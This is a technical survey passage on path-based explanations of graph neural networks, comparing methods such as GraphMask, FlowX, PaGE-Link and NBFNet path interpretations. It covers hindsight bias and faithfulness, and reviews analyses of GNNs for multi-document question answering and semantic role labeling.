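A model is asked whether a star graph with four red, two blue and three green edges has more red edges than blue. It uses all six red and blue edges to answer "yes". But a single red edge is enough to reproduce that answer, since one is more than zero, so erasure search keeps only one of the six, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 16.7%. When the answer is "no", the search can delete every edge, because zero is not more than zero. This is hindsight bias, which arises because the search is given the answer in advance.

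The three-word network has the same problem. Suppose a classifier labels the phrase positive whenever the output is above zero. The output is 7, but any one of the five walks with positive relevance is enough for that label. Erasure search would keep the two messages of one such walk, and its objective doesn't determine which one.

Amortisation prevents this on the star task. The gate classifier receives the query and the colour of one edge, but not the other edges or the answer. It therefore can't select a single red edge to keep or determine whether red is more common than blue. To preserve the answers across the whole dataset, it has to keep every edge of both colours. The two versions of GraphMask have the same objective, so the rise in F1 from 41.2 to 99.4 is good evidence that amortisation causes the improvement.

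One could defend erasure search as correctly identifying which edges are sufficient for this output. That can be useful, but it doesn't describe how the model counted.

Integrated gradients found most of the right edges without any training. Its errors came mainly from the cut-off, because its scores varied in size with the number of edges in the graph. Schlichtkrull and colleagues expect it to do worse in deeper networks, where it underestimates the importance of information that travels a long way. The method gradually turns all edges on together, and a path of three edges at strength t delivers only t³ of its full value. In a linear network, each of the three edges then receives a third of the path's credit, while a single direct edge with the same effect receives full credit. The star has only one layer, so the experiment can't reveal this weakness or show whether GraphMask recovers paths.

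### The limits of amortisation

In a deeper network, the gate classifier has less protection against hindsight bias. The node vectors may already contain most of the information that determines the prediction before the top layer, so a classifier that receives them could learn to keep only the messages that support the answer. Amortisation still made a large difference on one three-layer question-answering model. About half of the edges GraphMask kept were in the bottom layer, whose removal hurt accuracy most, while 91% of the edges kept by the non-amortised version were in the top layer.

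Amortisation can also make an explanation too large. If messages from "not" usually matter, the gate classifier may keep one even in a sentence where a later layer doesn't use it, because the classifier has no information about later layers. GraphMask's output is therefore closer to a list of messages that could have mattered, given what the model had computed by the layer where each message is sent.

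The tolerance also applies to the dataset as a whole. Individual predictions can change even if the average difference is small, so each example needs the comparison in the last step. If the prediction has changed, the closed gates are not evidence that the messages were unnecessary.

### Training time

GraphMask takes at most twice as long per training iteration as the model it explains, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. But large graphs can require a change to the gate classifier. Many GNNs combine messages by matrix multiplication without computing each one separately, and computing a message for every possible pair of nodes would take too much computation. For these networks, GraphMask uses a faster classifier that receives only the node vectors.

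Xiong and colleagues left GraphMask out of their comparison because they say it is several orders of magnitude slower than AMP-ave, their search for the top walks. They give no timing for it and don't say whether their estimate includes training. Including training matters because GraphMask trains once, then needs only two runs of the model and the gate computations for each new example. If training took three hours and another method took one second longer than GraphMask per explanation, GraphMask would save time after 10,800 explanations. That could be worthwhile for studying a model across a whole test set, but not for explaining a single molecule. GraphMask also needs a training dataset, whereas AMP-ave needs only the model and one graph.

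PGExplainer, which other researchers developed at about the same time, also trains one network to choose edges across many graphs. According to *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022), it has the same objective as GNNExplainer but explains new examples much faster.

### Do the remaining edges form paths?

A reader can join GraphMask's remaining edges into chains, but the method never tests a chain as a whole. PGExplainer has a similar limitation because it treats the choices of different edges as conditionally independent, as *Probing GNN Explainers* describes.

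Suppose node B holds two numbers. In the first layer, A sends it (2, 0) and E sends it (0, 3), so B holds (2, 3). In the second layer, C reads only B's second number and D reads only its first. The output is the sum of C and D, which is 5. With a baseline of zero, closing any of the four gates changes the output:

| Closed gate | Output |
| --- | --- |
| A → B | 3 |
| E → B | 2 |
| B → C | 2 |
| B → D | 3 |

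A mask that preserves the output of 5 must therefore keep all four edges, which form four chains. Two of these chains carry no information, because nothing from A reaches the output through C and nothing from E reaches it through D. A reader who treated every chain as a relevant path would wrongly include these two. GNN-LRP with γ = 0 would give both a relevance of zero.

An experimenter can test the chain from A through B to C by computing B's message to C as if A had sent nothing, while leaving B's message to D unchanged. The output stays at 5, so A did not influence it through this chain. The same test on the chain through D lowers the output to 3. GraphMask doesn't run this test, and running it on every chain would again take time that grows with the number of walks.

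Closed gates are more informative than open ones. If the gate from A to B is closed and the prediction is unchanged, the message's specific content was not needed on any route through that edge. However, the gates depend on the node vectors, so the pattern of open and closed gates can itself pass some information to later layers.

Chains may also stop partway, because the gate classifier's decisions can't depend on later gates. It may keep a first-layer message to B even though every gate out of B is closed in the next layer. A reader should discard such messages before looking for paths.

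An open gate also does not show how much of a message reached the output. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example in which each attention weight in the last layer is about 0.25, so information from the first layer reaches the output at roughly a quarter of its strength. The paper therefore adjusts an edge's contribution for the other edges between it and the output, using attention weights instead of a learned mask.

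### FlowX

FlowX, by Gui and colleagues, uses deletion to score whole walks. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the total when the player joins, over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Here the players are walks and the total is the model's output. Since an experimenter can't delete one walk without affecting others, FlowX deletes messages and divides the effects among the walks:

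1. Put all the messages, from every layer, in random order.
2. Delete the next message and record how far the output falls.
3. Divide this fall equally among the walks that the deletion has just cut.
4. Continue until no messages are left. Every walk now has one score.
5. Repeat with new random orders, usually 50 in total. Average each walk's scores separately for each position in the order at which the walk was cut.

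FlowX approximates a walk's Shapley value by adding up the walk's averages. In the three-word network, suppose FlowX first deletes the second-layer message from "very" to "good". This cuts two walks and lowers the output from 7 to 3, so each walk receives 2, although their relevances are 3 and 1. If FlowX instead starts with the first-layer message from "good" to "very", it cuts only one walk to "good", which receives the correct score of 3. The table compares each walk's relevance with its average score over all possible orders.

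| Walk | Relevance | Average score from deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good, good, good | 3 | 2.13 |
| very, good, good | 1 | 0.88 |
| not, good, good | −2 | −1.00 |
| good, very, good | 3 | 2.67 |
| very, very, good | 1 | 1.33 |
| good, not, good | 3 | 2.17 |
| not, not, good | −2 | −1.17 |

Both columns add up to 7, apart from rounding. But equal division brings the scores of walks that share a message closer together, and more sampling would not correct this. The exact Shapley values equal the relevances in this additive network, so the sampled scores differ from the values they are meant to approximate. The order within each group is still correct, but the first walk now ranks below "good, not, good", although their relevances are equal.

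FlowX then trains a set of weights, one for each position in the deletion order. A walk's final score is the weighted sum of its average scores. FlowX adds the final scores of all walks that use a message to get a mask for that message. One version trains the weights so that deleting the highest-scoring messages changes the prediction (a necessary explanation), and another so that keeping only those messages preserves it (a sufficient explanation). Both train separately on each graph with access to the model's prediction, so hindsight bias is possible here too. Sharing the weights among all walks limits how closely they can fit one example, but Gui and colleagues do not run a test like the one with coloured edges.

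### The cost and results of FlowX

The model runs once per message for each random order. Xiong and colleagues' infection graphs have about 5,000 messages in each of four layers, so 50 orders would take about a million runs. A graphics card can do many of these at once, but memory use is harder to reduce. FlowX stores scores for every walk, so it still has the problem that Xiong and colleagues' search was designed to solve. Gui and colleagues tested only networks with two or three layers.

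Gui and colleagues compared FlowX with ten other methods on nine datasets, including molecules, sentiment trees and synthetic graphs. They converted all explanations to edge scores and compared them at equal sizes. Deleting the edges chosen by the version of FlowX trained for necessity changed the predictions more than deleting those chosen by the other methods. The version trained for sufficiency beat most methods on nearly all datasets. The clearest exception was the sentiment data, where it did worse than RC-Explainer, which starts with an empty subgraph and builds it up step by step. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two keywords are often enough for a sentiment prediction, which suits a method that starts small.

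The trained versions have an advantage in these results because their training objectives closely match the evaluation measures. Even without this training, FlowX did better than most methods on necessity. As with node-flipping, the comparison doesn't show whether FlowX finds the right walks.

A synthetic traffic task tests this more directly. Each graph is a small road network in which three streams of cars or bicycles pass through one congested junction, and the model predicts which type of traffic has more streams. Gui and colleagues went down each method's ranking until they had covered all the true streams, then measured the share of items they had not needed. Methods that score walks did better than methods that score edges, but the first group's results are percentages of all walks and the second group's are percentages of all edges, and there are usually many more walks. A perfect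 edge ranking that needs 6 of 38 edges would get 84%, while a poor walk ranking that needs 50 of 500 walks would get 90%. The task shows that walks can identify which road each stream took, but these percentages don't measure how much better walk scores are.

### Learning a mask for each walk

Gui and colleagues also tested FlowMask, a variant that skips the sampling and trains one number for each walk. Each message's mask is the sum of the numbers for all walks that use that message, and FlowMask optimises the same objective as GNNExplainer. It did better than GNNExplainer on seven of nine datasets for necessity and on six for sufficiency.

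Gui and colleagues attribute the improvement to finer-grained explanations. But FlowMask also allows a different mask in each layer, while GNNExplainer normally uses one mask for all layers, so the advantage may come from separating the layers. Comparing FlowMask with a version of GNNExplainer that has a separate mask for each layer would help settle this.

The walk scores are also uncertain, because they affect the prediction only through the masks on individual messages. Many different sets of walk scores give the same masks and therefore the same prediction, just as six edge scores can't determine the scores of the nine walks through "good". FlowMask can therefore find a good set of messages without determining which walks through them mattered.

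### Weakening one message at a time

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FSX*, criticise FlowX for its heavy sampling and for treating walks separately from the structure of the input graph. Their method weakens each message in each layer in turn, multiplying it by a factor below 1, and records the absolute change in the output. It then selects the K messages with the largest effects and uses their nodes and edges as a candidate subgraph. Finally, it scores the nodes with a calculation similar to the Shapley value, but only within this subgraph, which limits the number of combinations.

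Feng and colleagues describe the first stage in their abstract as a single forward pass, but their algorithm runs the model once for every edge in every layer. For the infection graphs, that would be about 20,000 runs, compared with a million for FlowX. They report that their method runs much faster than existing ones. In the abstract they describe its explanations as superior in fidelity, but in the introduction they call its performance comparable.

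Testing messages one at a time can underrate those that carry duplicate information, as with any single deletion. It can also pick out only part of a path. In the three-word network, with a factor of zero, the four messages with the largest effects include the first-layer message from "good" to "not", which changes the output by 3. They don't include the second-layer message from "not" to "good", which changes it by only 1 because the two walks through it have relevances of 3 and −2. But the first-layer message can reach the output only through this second one. FSX's final scores are for nodes, so they wouldn't show that the path is incomplete.

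## How are scores turned into paths that a person can read?

A list of walk scores or open gates is hard to read, so someone has to decide how many walks to show, which ones to merge, and whether the result must connect the input to the output. Every choice loses some information, and some displays include paths the model may never have used.

### Listing and merging walks

The simplest display lists the K walks with the highest relevance. In the three-word network with an output of 7, the top three are "good, good, good", "good, very, good" and "good, not, good", each with a relevance of 3. They add up to 9, more than the output, because the list leaves out the negative walks. All three start at "good", so the list doesn't show what "not" itself contributed.

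Merging the walks that follow the same path changes the picture.

| Path | Walks | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good | 1 | 3 |
| good → very → good | 1 | 3 |
| good → not → good | 1 | 3 |
| very → good | 2 | 2 |
| not → good | 2 | −4 |

The path "not → good" now has the largest relevance in absolute value. It ranked lower before because its relevance was split between two walks. Deeper networks split a path's relevance among more walks. With six layers and self-loops, a one-step path corresponds to 6 walks and a three-step path to 20. Merging these walks discards the layer at which each step occurs, which most readers don't need.

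Merging the results of a top-K search doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search may return only some of a path's walks. The exact total for a given path is easy to compute, since in each layer the information either stays at its current node or moves to the next one on the path, but finding the path with the largest total is harder.

Pooling paths more coarsely shortens the display, but the right score depends on what the reader wants to know. The score for "not" is −4 if you count only the walks that start at the word, but −1 if you count every walk that visits it. A reader who saw only the −1 might think the word hardly mattered, even though its score combines contributions of 3 and −4 that nearly cancel. Pooling by bags of edges can also merge different paths that use the same edges in a different order, such as "good → very → good → not → good" and "good → not → good → very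 → good" in a four-layer network.

### Joining retained edges

With a mask for each layer, such as GraphMask's, the reader can start at the output and follow the edges whose gates are open backwards. This can produce a very long list of chains. If three words are all connected to each other and to themselves, and every gate is open, 21 edges over three layers lead to one output word, and they form 27 chains. Over six layers, 48 edges form 729 chains. The gates are nearly all 0 or 1, so they can't be used to rank the chains, and some chains may carry no information. Drawing the edges and marking their layers is therefore more accurate than listing every chain as a path.

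A mask that covers the whole network at once may give its highest scores to edges that don't connect. *ExPath* (2025), which extracts pathways from biological networks, therefore measures the extracted subgraph's diameter and the longest path left in it. These measures can detect breaks in a path, but they don't test whether the model used the path.

### PaGE-Link

Another option is to search only for connected paths. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for link prediction, where a model predicts whether an edge is missing between two nodes, such as a customer and a product the customer might like. Its graphs have several types of node, including customers, products and product attributes. It looks for short paths that avoid nodes with many neighbours. If a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies, a path through "vanilla" is more informative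 than one through "grocery", which connects to many more products.

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Collect all nodes within L steps of either end of the link, where L is the number of GNN layers.
2. Repeatedly remove nodes that have fewer than k edges, but always keep the two ends.
3. Give each remaining edge a mask value between 0 and 1.
4. Score paths between the two ends with the formula below, and find the five best with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.
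5. Adjust the mask by gradient descent so that the model still predicts the link. At the same time, raise the values on the edges of the five paths and lower the others.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the mask settles, then show the best paths that fit within a chosen number of edges.

path score = sum over its edges of [log(mask value) − log(number of neighbours of the node the edge leads to)]

The second term can outweigh the evidence from the model. Suppose both edges through "grocery" have a mask value of 0.9 and both edges through "vanilla" have 0.3, while "grocery" has 500 neighbours and "vanilla" has 5. Before taking logarithms, "grocery" contributes 0.9 × 0.9 / 500 = 0.0016 and "vanilla" contributes 0.3 × 0.3 / 5 = 0.018. The "vanilla" path scores 11 times higher, although the mask suggests that the model relies more on "grocery". If the "vanilla" path is among the best five and the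 "grocery" path isn't, step 5 raises the mask on "vanilla" and lowers it on "grocery". The final mask therefore combines what the model used with what Zhang and colleagues consider a good explanation.

The time for each round grows in proportion to the number of edges left after pruning. Pruning saves a modest amount of time. In a large random graph with seven neighbours per node, removing nodes with fewer than five edges leaves about 69% of the nodes and edges. In tests on graphs with 20 to 5,500 edges, total running time grew linearly.

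To test the paths, Zhang and colleagues added "likes" edges between authors and papers in a citation network. They added an edge only where a short path without high-degree nodes already joined the two, then trained a GNN to predict the new edges. They counted up to five of these short paths as the correct explanation. They also built a synthetic shopping graph in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of links for which the highest-scoring edges included at least one complete correct path.

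| Edges kept | PaGE-Link, citations | GNNExplainer, citations | PaGE-Link, shopping | GNNExplainer, shopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| 50 | 19.4 | 0.2 | 70.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 42.5 | 1.9 | 79.0 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 64.5 | 6.4 | 90.7 | 4.6 |

GNNExplainer, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to link prediction, did much better when they evaluated it on individual edges instead of whole paths. On the citation graph, its mask ranked a correct edge above an incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 93% for PaGE-Link. A mask can therefore rank edges fairly well and still rarely contain a whole path. The table understates PaGE-Link's performance because it gives results for the mask, not for the paths from the final search. Zhang and colleagues report that those paths reach a perfect hit rate when the budget is large enough.

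The test favours PaGE-Link, however, because the correct paths follow the same rule that the method optimises. A search for short paths through low-degree nodes might do well without using the model. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a later method for explaining GNNs that reason over paths, compares learned explainers with baselines of this kind, breadth-first search and random walks, to check that the explainers find more than nearby nodes. Its explanations range from 25 to 1,000 edges, and few people could read one near the upper limit.

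### Paths that exist and routes the model used

Even a correct PaGE-Link path may not be a route that a message took. The GNN that Zhang and colleagues explain computes a vector for each end of the link separately, then compares the two vectors. If the GNN has two layers, a message can travel at most two steps, so none can travel the whole three-step path from a customer to cookies, to "vanilla", to ice cream. Information about "vanilla" could still reach the customer in two steps and the ice cream in one, and the comparison could detect the match. Information about the cookies could also reach both ends, and the displayed path would be the same in either case.

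The existence of a path is weak evidence that the model relied on it. Zhang and colleagues observe that when a model predicts a link, many paths usually connect the two nodes. An explainer that must return a path will therefore nearly always find one, even if the model relied on something else.

Paths more closely match the routes that information takes in NBFNet, a link-prediction network introduced in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). To predict a relation from a source node, NBFNet places a vector for that relation on the source and zeros on all other nodes. Each layer then passes messages outwards, so information travels from the source to the target. In the simplest version, a message is the sender's vector multiplied by a vector for the edge's relation, and each node adds up the messages it receives. The target's final vector is then a sum over all paths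 from the source, and each path contributes the product of its edge vectors. The trained network adds nonlinear functions, which make this sum inexact, and Zhu and colleagues give no bound on the error.

The design didn't reduce accuracy. On FB15k-237, a standard knowledge graph (a graph of entities joined by named relations), NBFNet ranked the correct answer first in 32.1% of cases, compared with 18.2% for RGCN, the type of GNN that PaGE-Link explains. NBFNet took 4 minutes on the test set and RGCN took 18 seconds, because NBFNet needs a separate run for every combination of source and relation. NBFNet's accuracy barely improved beyond six layers, which suggests that paths longer than six steps add little.

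### Path interpretations in NBFNet

Zhu and colleagues define a path's importance as the derivative of the prediction with respect to that path. There are too many paths to compute this for each one, so they approximate it:

1. Run the network on the query and compute the gradient of the prediction for every edge.
2. Start at the source and extend paths one edge at a time, adding up the edge gradients.
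3. At each step, keep only a few of the best partial paths, a procedure known as beam search.
4. Return the k paths to the target with the highest sums.

This needs one backward pass and a search whose time grows roughly with the number of edges, the number of steps and the number of partial paths kept. But the sum of edge gradients can be misleading, because each gradient includes the effect of every path through that edge. In the earlier four-edge network, node B passes to C only what came from E, and to D only what came from A. The gradients are 2 for A → B, 3 for E → B, 3 for B → C and 2 for B → D.

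| Chain | Sum of gradients | Actual contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E → B → C | 6 | 3 |
| A → B → C | 5 | 0 |
| E → B → D | 5 | 0 |
| A → B → D | 4 | 2 |

The two chains that carry nothing rank above one that carries 2. Adding gradients also favours long paths, because each extra edge with a positive gradient raises the sum. Zhu and colleagues leave a better approximation to future work.

Three predictions illustrate the method. The network predicted that the comedian O. Hardy was American, and the top path, with a weight of 0.243, runs through R. Little, an American who impersonated him. The second path, with a weight of 0.224, runs through Hardy's Scottish American ethnicity. Neither path is convincing evidence of his nationality, but if the network did use the impersonator, a developer needs to know that. For the prediction that the film *Pearl Harbor* is in Japanese, both top paths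 go from an actor to Japan. One continues to Japan's official language and scores 0.208. The other takes an extra step through the Japanese series *Yu-Gi-Oh!* and scores 0.211. The longer path may rank first only because its score includes one more edge.

### GNN-RAG

In some current systems, the reader of the path is a language model. Mavromatis and Karypis (2025), in *GNN-RAG*, use a GNN to find candidate answers in a knowledge graph and then give a language model the paths that lead to them. For the question "Which language do Jamaican people speak?", the procedure is:

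1. Extract the part of the graph around "Jamaica".
2. Run a six-layer GNN that gives every node a probability of being an answer. In this example, the candidates are English, Jamaican English, French and Caribbean.
3. Find the shortest paths in the knowledge graph from "Jamaica" to each candidate.
4. Write the paths out as text, such as "Jamaica → close_to → Haiti → official_language → French", and give them to the language model with the question.

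The language model answers "English, Jamaican English". It can reject French because the text shows that the connection runs through Haiti.

On a benchmark of complex questions, GNN-RAG reached an F1 score of 59.4, compared with 47.8 for the GNN alone and 56.2 for a rival system in which a language model proposes the paths. GNN-RAG's paths were also shorter than the rival's, with a median of 114 tokens per question compared with 201. These results suggest that the paths help the language model choose an answer.

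These paths reveal very little about the GNN, though. In the first version of the paper, Mavromatis and Karypis (2024) explain that NetworkX, an ordinary graph library, computes the shortest paths. The GNN affects them only through its choice of candidates. The same candidates would produce the same paths if they came from a different GNN or a list typed by hand. The path to French shows that the GNN gave French a high probability and that the graph connects French to Jamaica, but not that the GNN used the edge to Haiti.

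The GNN computes something closer to a route. Its layers assign a weight to each node, starting from the entities in the question, and use these weights to scale the messages. Halfway through, the process restarts from those entities. The shortest-path search does not use the weights or the restart. To find out whether the GNN used a displayed path, an experimenter would have to run a deletion test or score the walks.

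Mavromatis and Karypis also discuss "faithfulness" in the first version, but they mean whether the language model follows the question and uses the right facts from the graph. A system can be faithful in that sense even if the paths give no accurate information about the GNN.

The shortest path may not justify the answer. In an example from *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025), one path connects Tupac Shakur to the film *Gridlock'd* through his acting role and another through a music recording, but only the first helps with a question about the character he played. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) notes that the number of equally short paths is likely to grow exponentially with distance, while at most one of them is the intended path. Some of the others still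 give valid reasoning.

Judging whether a path is valid can be difficult. For the question "Who were Demeter's siblings?", *Reward on Path* (2026) classifies a path from Demeter to her parents and then to their children as spurious. Yet a person's siblings are their parents' other children, and this path leads to Zeus, Hera, Poseidon, Hades and Hestia. A language model generated the path, so the example isn't evidence about any GNN.

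A single path also can't show reasoning that branches. In *S-Path-RAG* (2026), 62.3% of the reference reasoning chains for two question-answering benchmarks were linear, another 22.5% had branches that merged, and 15.2% split into branches. A reader would need at least a small subgraph to follow the rest of the chains, which weren't linear.

### Do people understand a model better with paths?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people preferred PaGE-Link's explanations to those of other methods. They picked 100 predicted links at random from the citation graph and showed respondents three explanations of each, one each from PaGE-Link and the adapted versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, without naming the methods. The respondents, who ranged from graduate students to professors and included some with no background in GNNs, chose the best explanation of why the model made its prediction.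 At least three people judged each link. About 79% of the 340 answers favoured PaGE-Link, compared with the 33% expected from random choices.

This is good evidence that people prefer PaGE-Link's explanations to the alternatives. But the respondents couldn't check which explanation matched the model, so their answers measure plausibility. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the path format from that of the content, because the other two methods often selected edges that didn't connect to the author or the paper. A connected subgraph might have done as well as a path.

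*GnnXemplar* (2025) surveys people on whether they prefer written rules or pictures of subgraphs as explanations of a model's overall behaviour. Text can describe node features that a drawing can't show, so the survey matches the information in the two formats as closely as possible. It doesn't include paths.

Neither survey tests whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. An experiment could give each group of people a different explanation of the same prediction (node scores, edge scores, a subgraph or paths) and ask them what would happen if a certain node were missing. Paths might help, since in the three-word network the walk scores correctly predicted the effect of removing "very" and the node scores didn't. The experiment would also need to check whether people actually do the arithmetic, and whether they can manage it with hundreds of paths.

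## What have path explanations shown about GNNs that process language?

Researchers have used GraphMask and GNN-LRP to analyse three GNNs that process language: one answers questions across several documents, one labels semantic roles, and one classifies sentiment. All three are older systems that get their word vectors from recurrent networks or fixed word lists instead of a large language model. The analyses show which edges the networks used, and some findings contradict the designers' assumptions. In a separate question-answering experiment, replacing the GNN with something close to a counter did not reduce accuracy, so a path that looks like reasoning may not reflect any.

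### Answering questions across documents

*Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2018) introduced a three-layer GNN for WikiHop, a dataset of questions that require combining several documents. One question is which country Thorildsplan is in. According to one document, it is a park in Stockholm, and according to another, Stockholm is the capital of Sweden. Each question comes with about 14 documents and 20 candidate answers on average.

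Each node of the graph is a mention of a candidate or of the question's subject. The graph has four types of edge:

- Match edges join mentions with identical text.
- Document edges join mentions in the same document.
- Coreference edges join mentions that a separate program judges to refer to the same thing.
- Complement edges join every pair of mentions that has no other edge.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed a version of this model that uses GloVe, a set of word vectors that don't depend on the surrounding text. As De Cao and colleagues point out, this version never processes the sentences around the mentions. Its input shows that "Stockholm" and "Sweden" occur in the same document, but not that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden. It still answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for the same model without the GNN.

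GraphMask, which learns to replace unnecessary messages with a baseline vector, kept 27% of the edges and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The last three columns below show what percentage of all retained edges belongs to each type and layer.

| Edge type | Share of the original graph | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | 8.1 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
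| Document | 13.2 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Coreference | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Complement | 73.5 | 31.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All types | 100 | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |

The model used complement edges only in the bottom layer, perhaps to give each mention a first summary of the rest of the graph. About 74% of the retained paths start with a complement edge and continue with one or two match or document edges. These paths are hard to interpret because a complement edge means only that two mentions have no other connection. The direction of an edge is also less informative than it may look in a diagram, because 98% of the retained edges in the middle layer had a retained edge running the other way between the same two mentions.

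The coreference result seems to conflict with an earlier experiment. De Cao and colleagues trained a version of their model with better word vectors but no coreference edges, and its accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 64.8%. On the hidden test set, the model scored higher without these edges (67.6% against 66.4%). They concluded that coreference played a marginal role. GraphMask still kept many coreference edges in the bottom layer, and only 2.3% of those duplicated a match edge, compared with 32.4% of all coreference edges in the data. The model therefore used coreference mainly where matching the text had failed.

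Both results can be true because a network trained without coreference edges can learn to rely on something else, whereas GraphMask examines a network that has already learned to use them. A network can also use information that doesn't make it more accurate.

### Do the paths lead from the question to the answer?

A chain of reasoning should start at the question's subject and end at the answer. The share of retained edges that lie on a path from the subject rises from 11.8% in the bottom layer to 42.7% in the middle and 73.8% at the top. Part of this rise is automatic, because an edge in the bottom layer can lie on such a path only if it starts at a mention of the subject, while one in the top layer can start at any mention that earlier edges have reached. Schlichtkrull and colleagues don't give the same figures for randomly chosen edges, so it's unclear how much of the rise reflects what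 the model learned.

The edges GraphMask retained connected the subject to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases, but they also connected it to the average candidate in 69.2%. A path to "Sweden" would therefore do little to explain why the model preferred Sweden to Denmark. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the GNN also passes evidence to the other candidates, which is reasonable for a model that has to compare them. Explaining the choice would require knowing what each path contributed, which GraphMask's open gates don't show.

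In the remaining 28% of cases, no retained path joined the subject to the predicted answer. The model can predict an answer without such a path because it attaches a vector for the question to every node before the first layer.

### Which layers did the model need?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked the explanations by removing all the edges from one layer at a time. The full model's accuracy was 59.0%. The table's third column shows each layer's loss of accuracy as a share of the three layers' total loss, and the last three columns show the share of importance each method assigned to the layer.

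| Layer | Accuracy without it (%) | Share of the losses (%) | GraphMask (%) | Integrated gradients (%) | GNNExplainer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | 33.1 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Middle | 41.6 | 34.6 | 28.8 | 33.0 | 11.9 |
| Top | 52.0 | 13.9 | 19.6 | 55.7 | 83.8 |

GraphMask's shares are close to the losses, while the other two methods rank the layers in the opposite order. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's results by hand and found hindsight bias. In most cases, GNNExplainer had kept only top-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer, which were enough to reproduce the prediction.

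The close agreement for GraphMask is partly luck, however, because its shares count edges, and the number of edges need not be proportional to their importance. The accuracy losses are also an imperfect measure of importance. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, accuracy was 45.2%, well above the 33.1% after removing the bottom layer alone. Removing more information should not help, so some of the damage in the layer test probably comes from giving the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The test is good evidence against GNNExplainer's ranking, but weaker evidence for GraphMask's exact proportions.

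More direct support for GraphMask comes from deleting a random quarter of the edges it kept, which lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 55.2%. Removing the edges it discarded, 73% of the graph, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the retained edges contain a lot that the model needed.

### Labelling who did what to whom

Semantic role labeling identifies the participants in an event. In a sentence about the company Sequa, which makes engines, "Sequa" is the doer of "makes" and "engines" is the thing affected. The word that denotes the event, a verb or a noun, is called the predicate. *Encoding Sentences with Graph Convolutional Networks for Semantic Role Labeling* (Marcheggiani and Titov, 2017) uses a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, followed by one GNN layer over the sentence's syntax tree. Messages pass both ways along each grammatical link. A classifier then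 assigns roles by comparing the predicate's vector with that of each other word.

The designers expected the GNN to help with words far from the predicate. About 20% of the participants in their English data are more than five words from the predicate, but only 9% are still that far if information can jump along one grammatical link. The GNN did help most at long distances. Overall, it raised the F1 score from 82.7 to 83.3 in English and from 75.2 to 77.1 in Chinese.

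Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to this model and to a two-layer version without the recurrent network. GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in the combined model and 16% in the GNN-only model, and F1 fell by less than one point in each. In the combined model, 88% of the retained edges pointed to words that the model gave a role. Most of the others pointed to participants in other events in the same sentence. The model relied mostly on subject and object links for verbs, and on links to modifiers for nouns. Several common types of link, including those for names and coordination, were entirely unnecessary.

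The next table shows how often GraphMask kept at least one edge on the path through the syntax tree from the predicate to a word with a predicted role.

| Predicate | Links in the path | GNN only (%) | Recurrent network and GNN (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Verb | 2 | 93 | 90 |
| Verb | 3 or more | 26 | 21 |
| Noun | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Noun | 2 | 70 | 11 |
| Noun | 3 or more | 44 | 27 |

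Both models nearly always used a direct link, but complete paths of more than one link were uncommon. The GNN-only model could use both links of a two-link path, but did so for only 19% of such paths from verbs and 45% of those from nouns. The combined model has one GNN layer, so it can use at most one link, and the recurrent network has to carry the information the rest of the way. GraphMask doesn't trace what happens in the recurrent network.

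Schlichtkrull and colleagues also plotted path use against the distance between the predicate and the word with the role. In the GNN-only model, path use increased with distance, although the table shows it falling as paths get longer. These results may be compatible, since two words can be far apart in a sentence and still have a direct grammatical link. In the combined model, path use fell with distance, but only for nouns. This fits poorly with the idea that the GNN is mainly useful for reaching distant words, at least for nouns.

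The trained model depends heavily on the GNN, even though adding the GNN brings only a small gain. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' reimplementation, deleting all the messages that GraphMask had kept lowered the combined model's F1 from 86.6 to 63.8. A model trained without a GNN loses less than one point in English. As with coreference, an explanation shows what a trained network depends on, but a different network might solve the task just as well without it.

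### Gates that scale messages

Marcheggiani and Titov's model multiplies every message by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the sender's vector and the type of link. They added the gates so that the model could give more weight to useful links and less to those the parser got wrong. Removing the gates and retraining lowered F1 by 0.3 points in English and 0.6 in Chinese. The gates therefore seem to provide a built-in explanation, and a reader might take a low gate to mean that the model did not use the message.

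Schlichtkrull and colleagues deleted every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the average. The average gate was 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.07, so the cutoff was about 0.09. This removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%, while GraphMask had removed 96% and lowered F1 by about half a point. GraphMask's learned baselines may explain part of the difference, but many messages with low gates clearly mattered.

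The gates seem to scale messages to a suitable size rather than select among them. For example, a gate of 0.08 on a message with a value of 50 delivers 4, while a gate of 0.3 on a message with a value of 5 delivers 1.5, so ranking the messages by gate alone would put them in the wrong order. The same problem could affect any explanation that reads importance directly from a network's internal weights, including attention weights.

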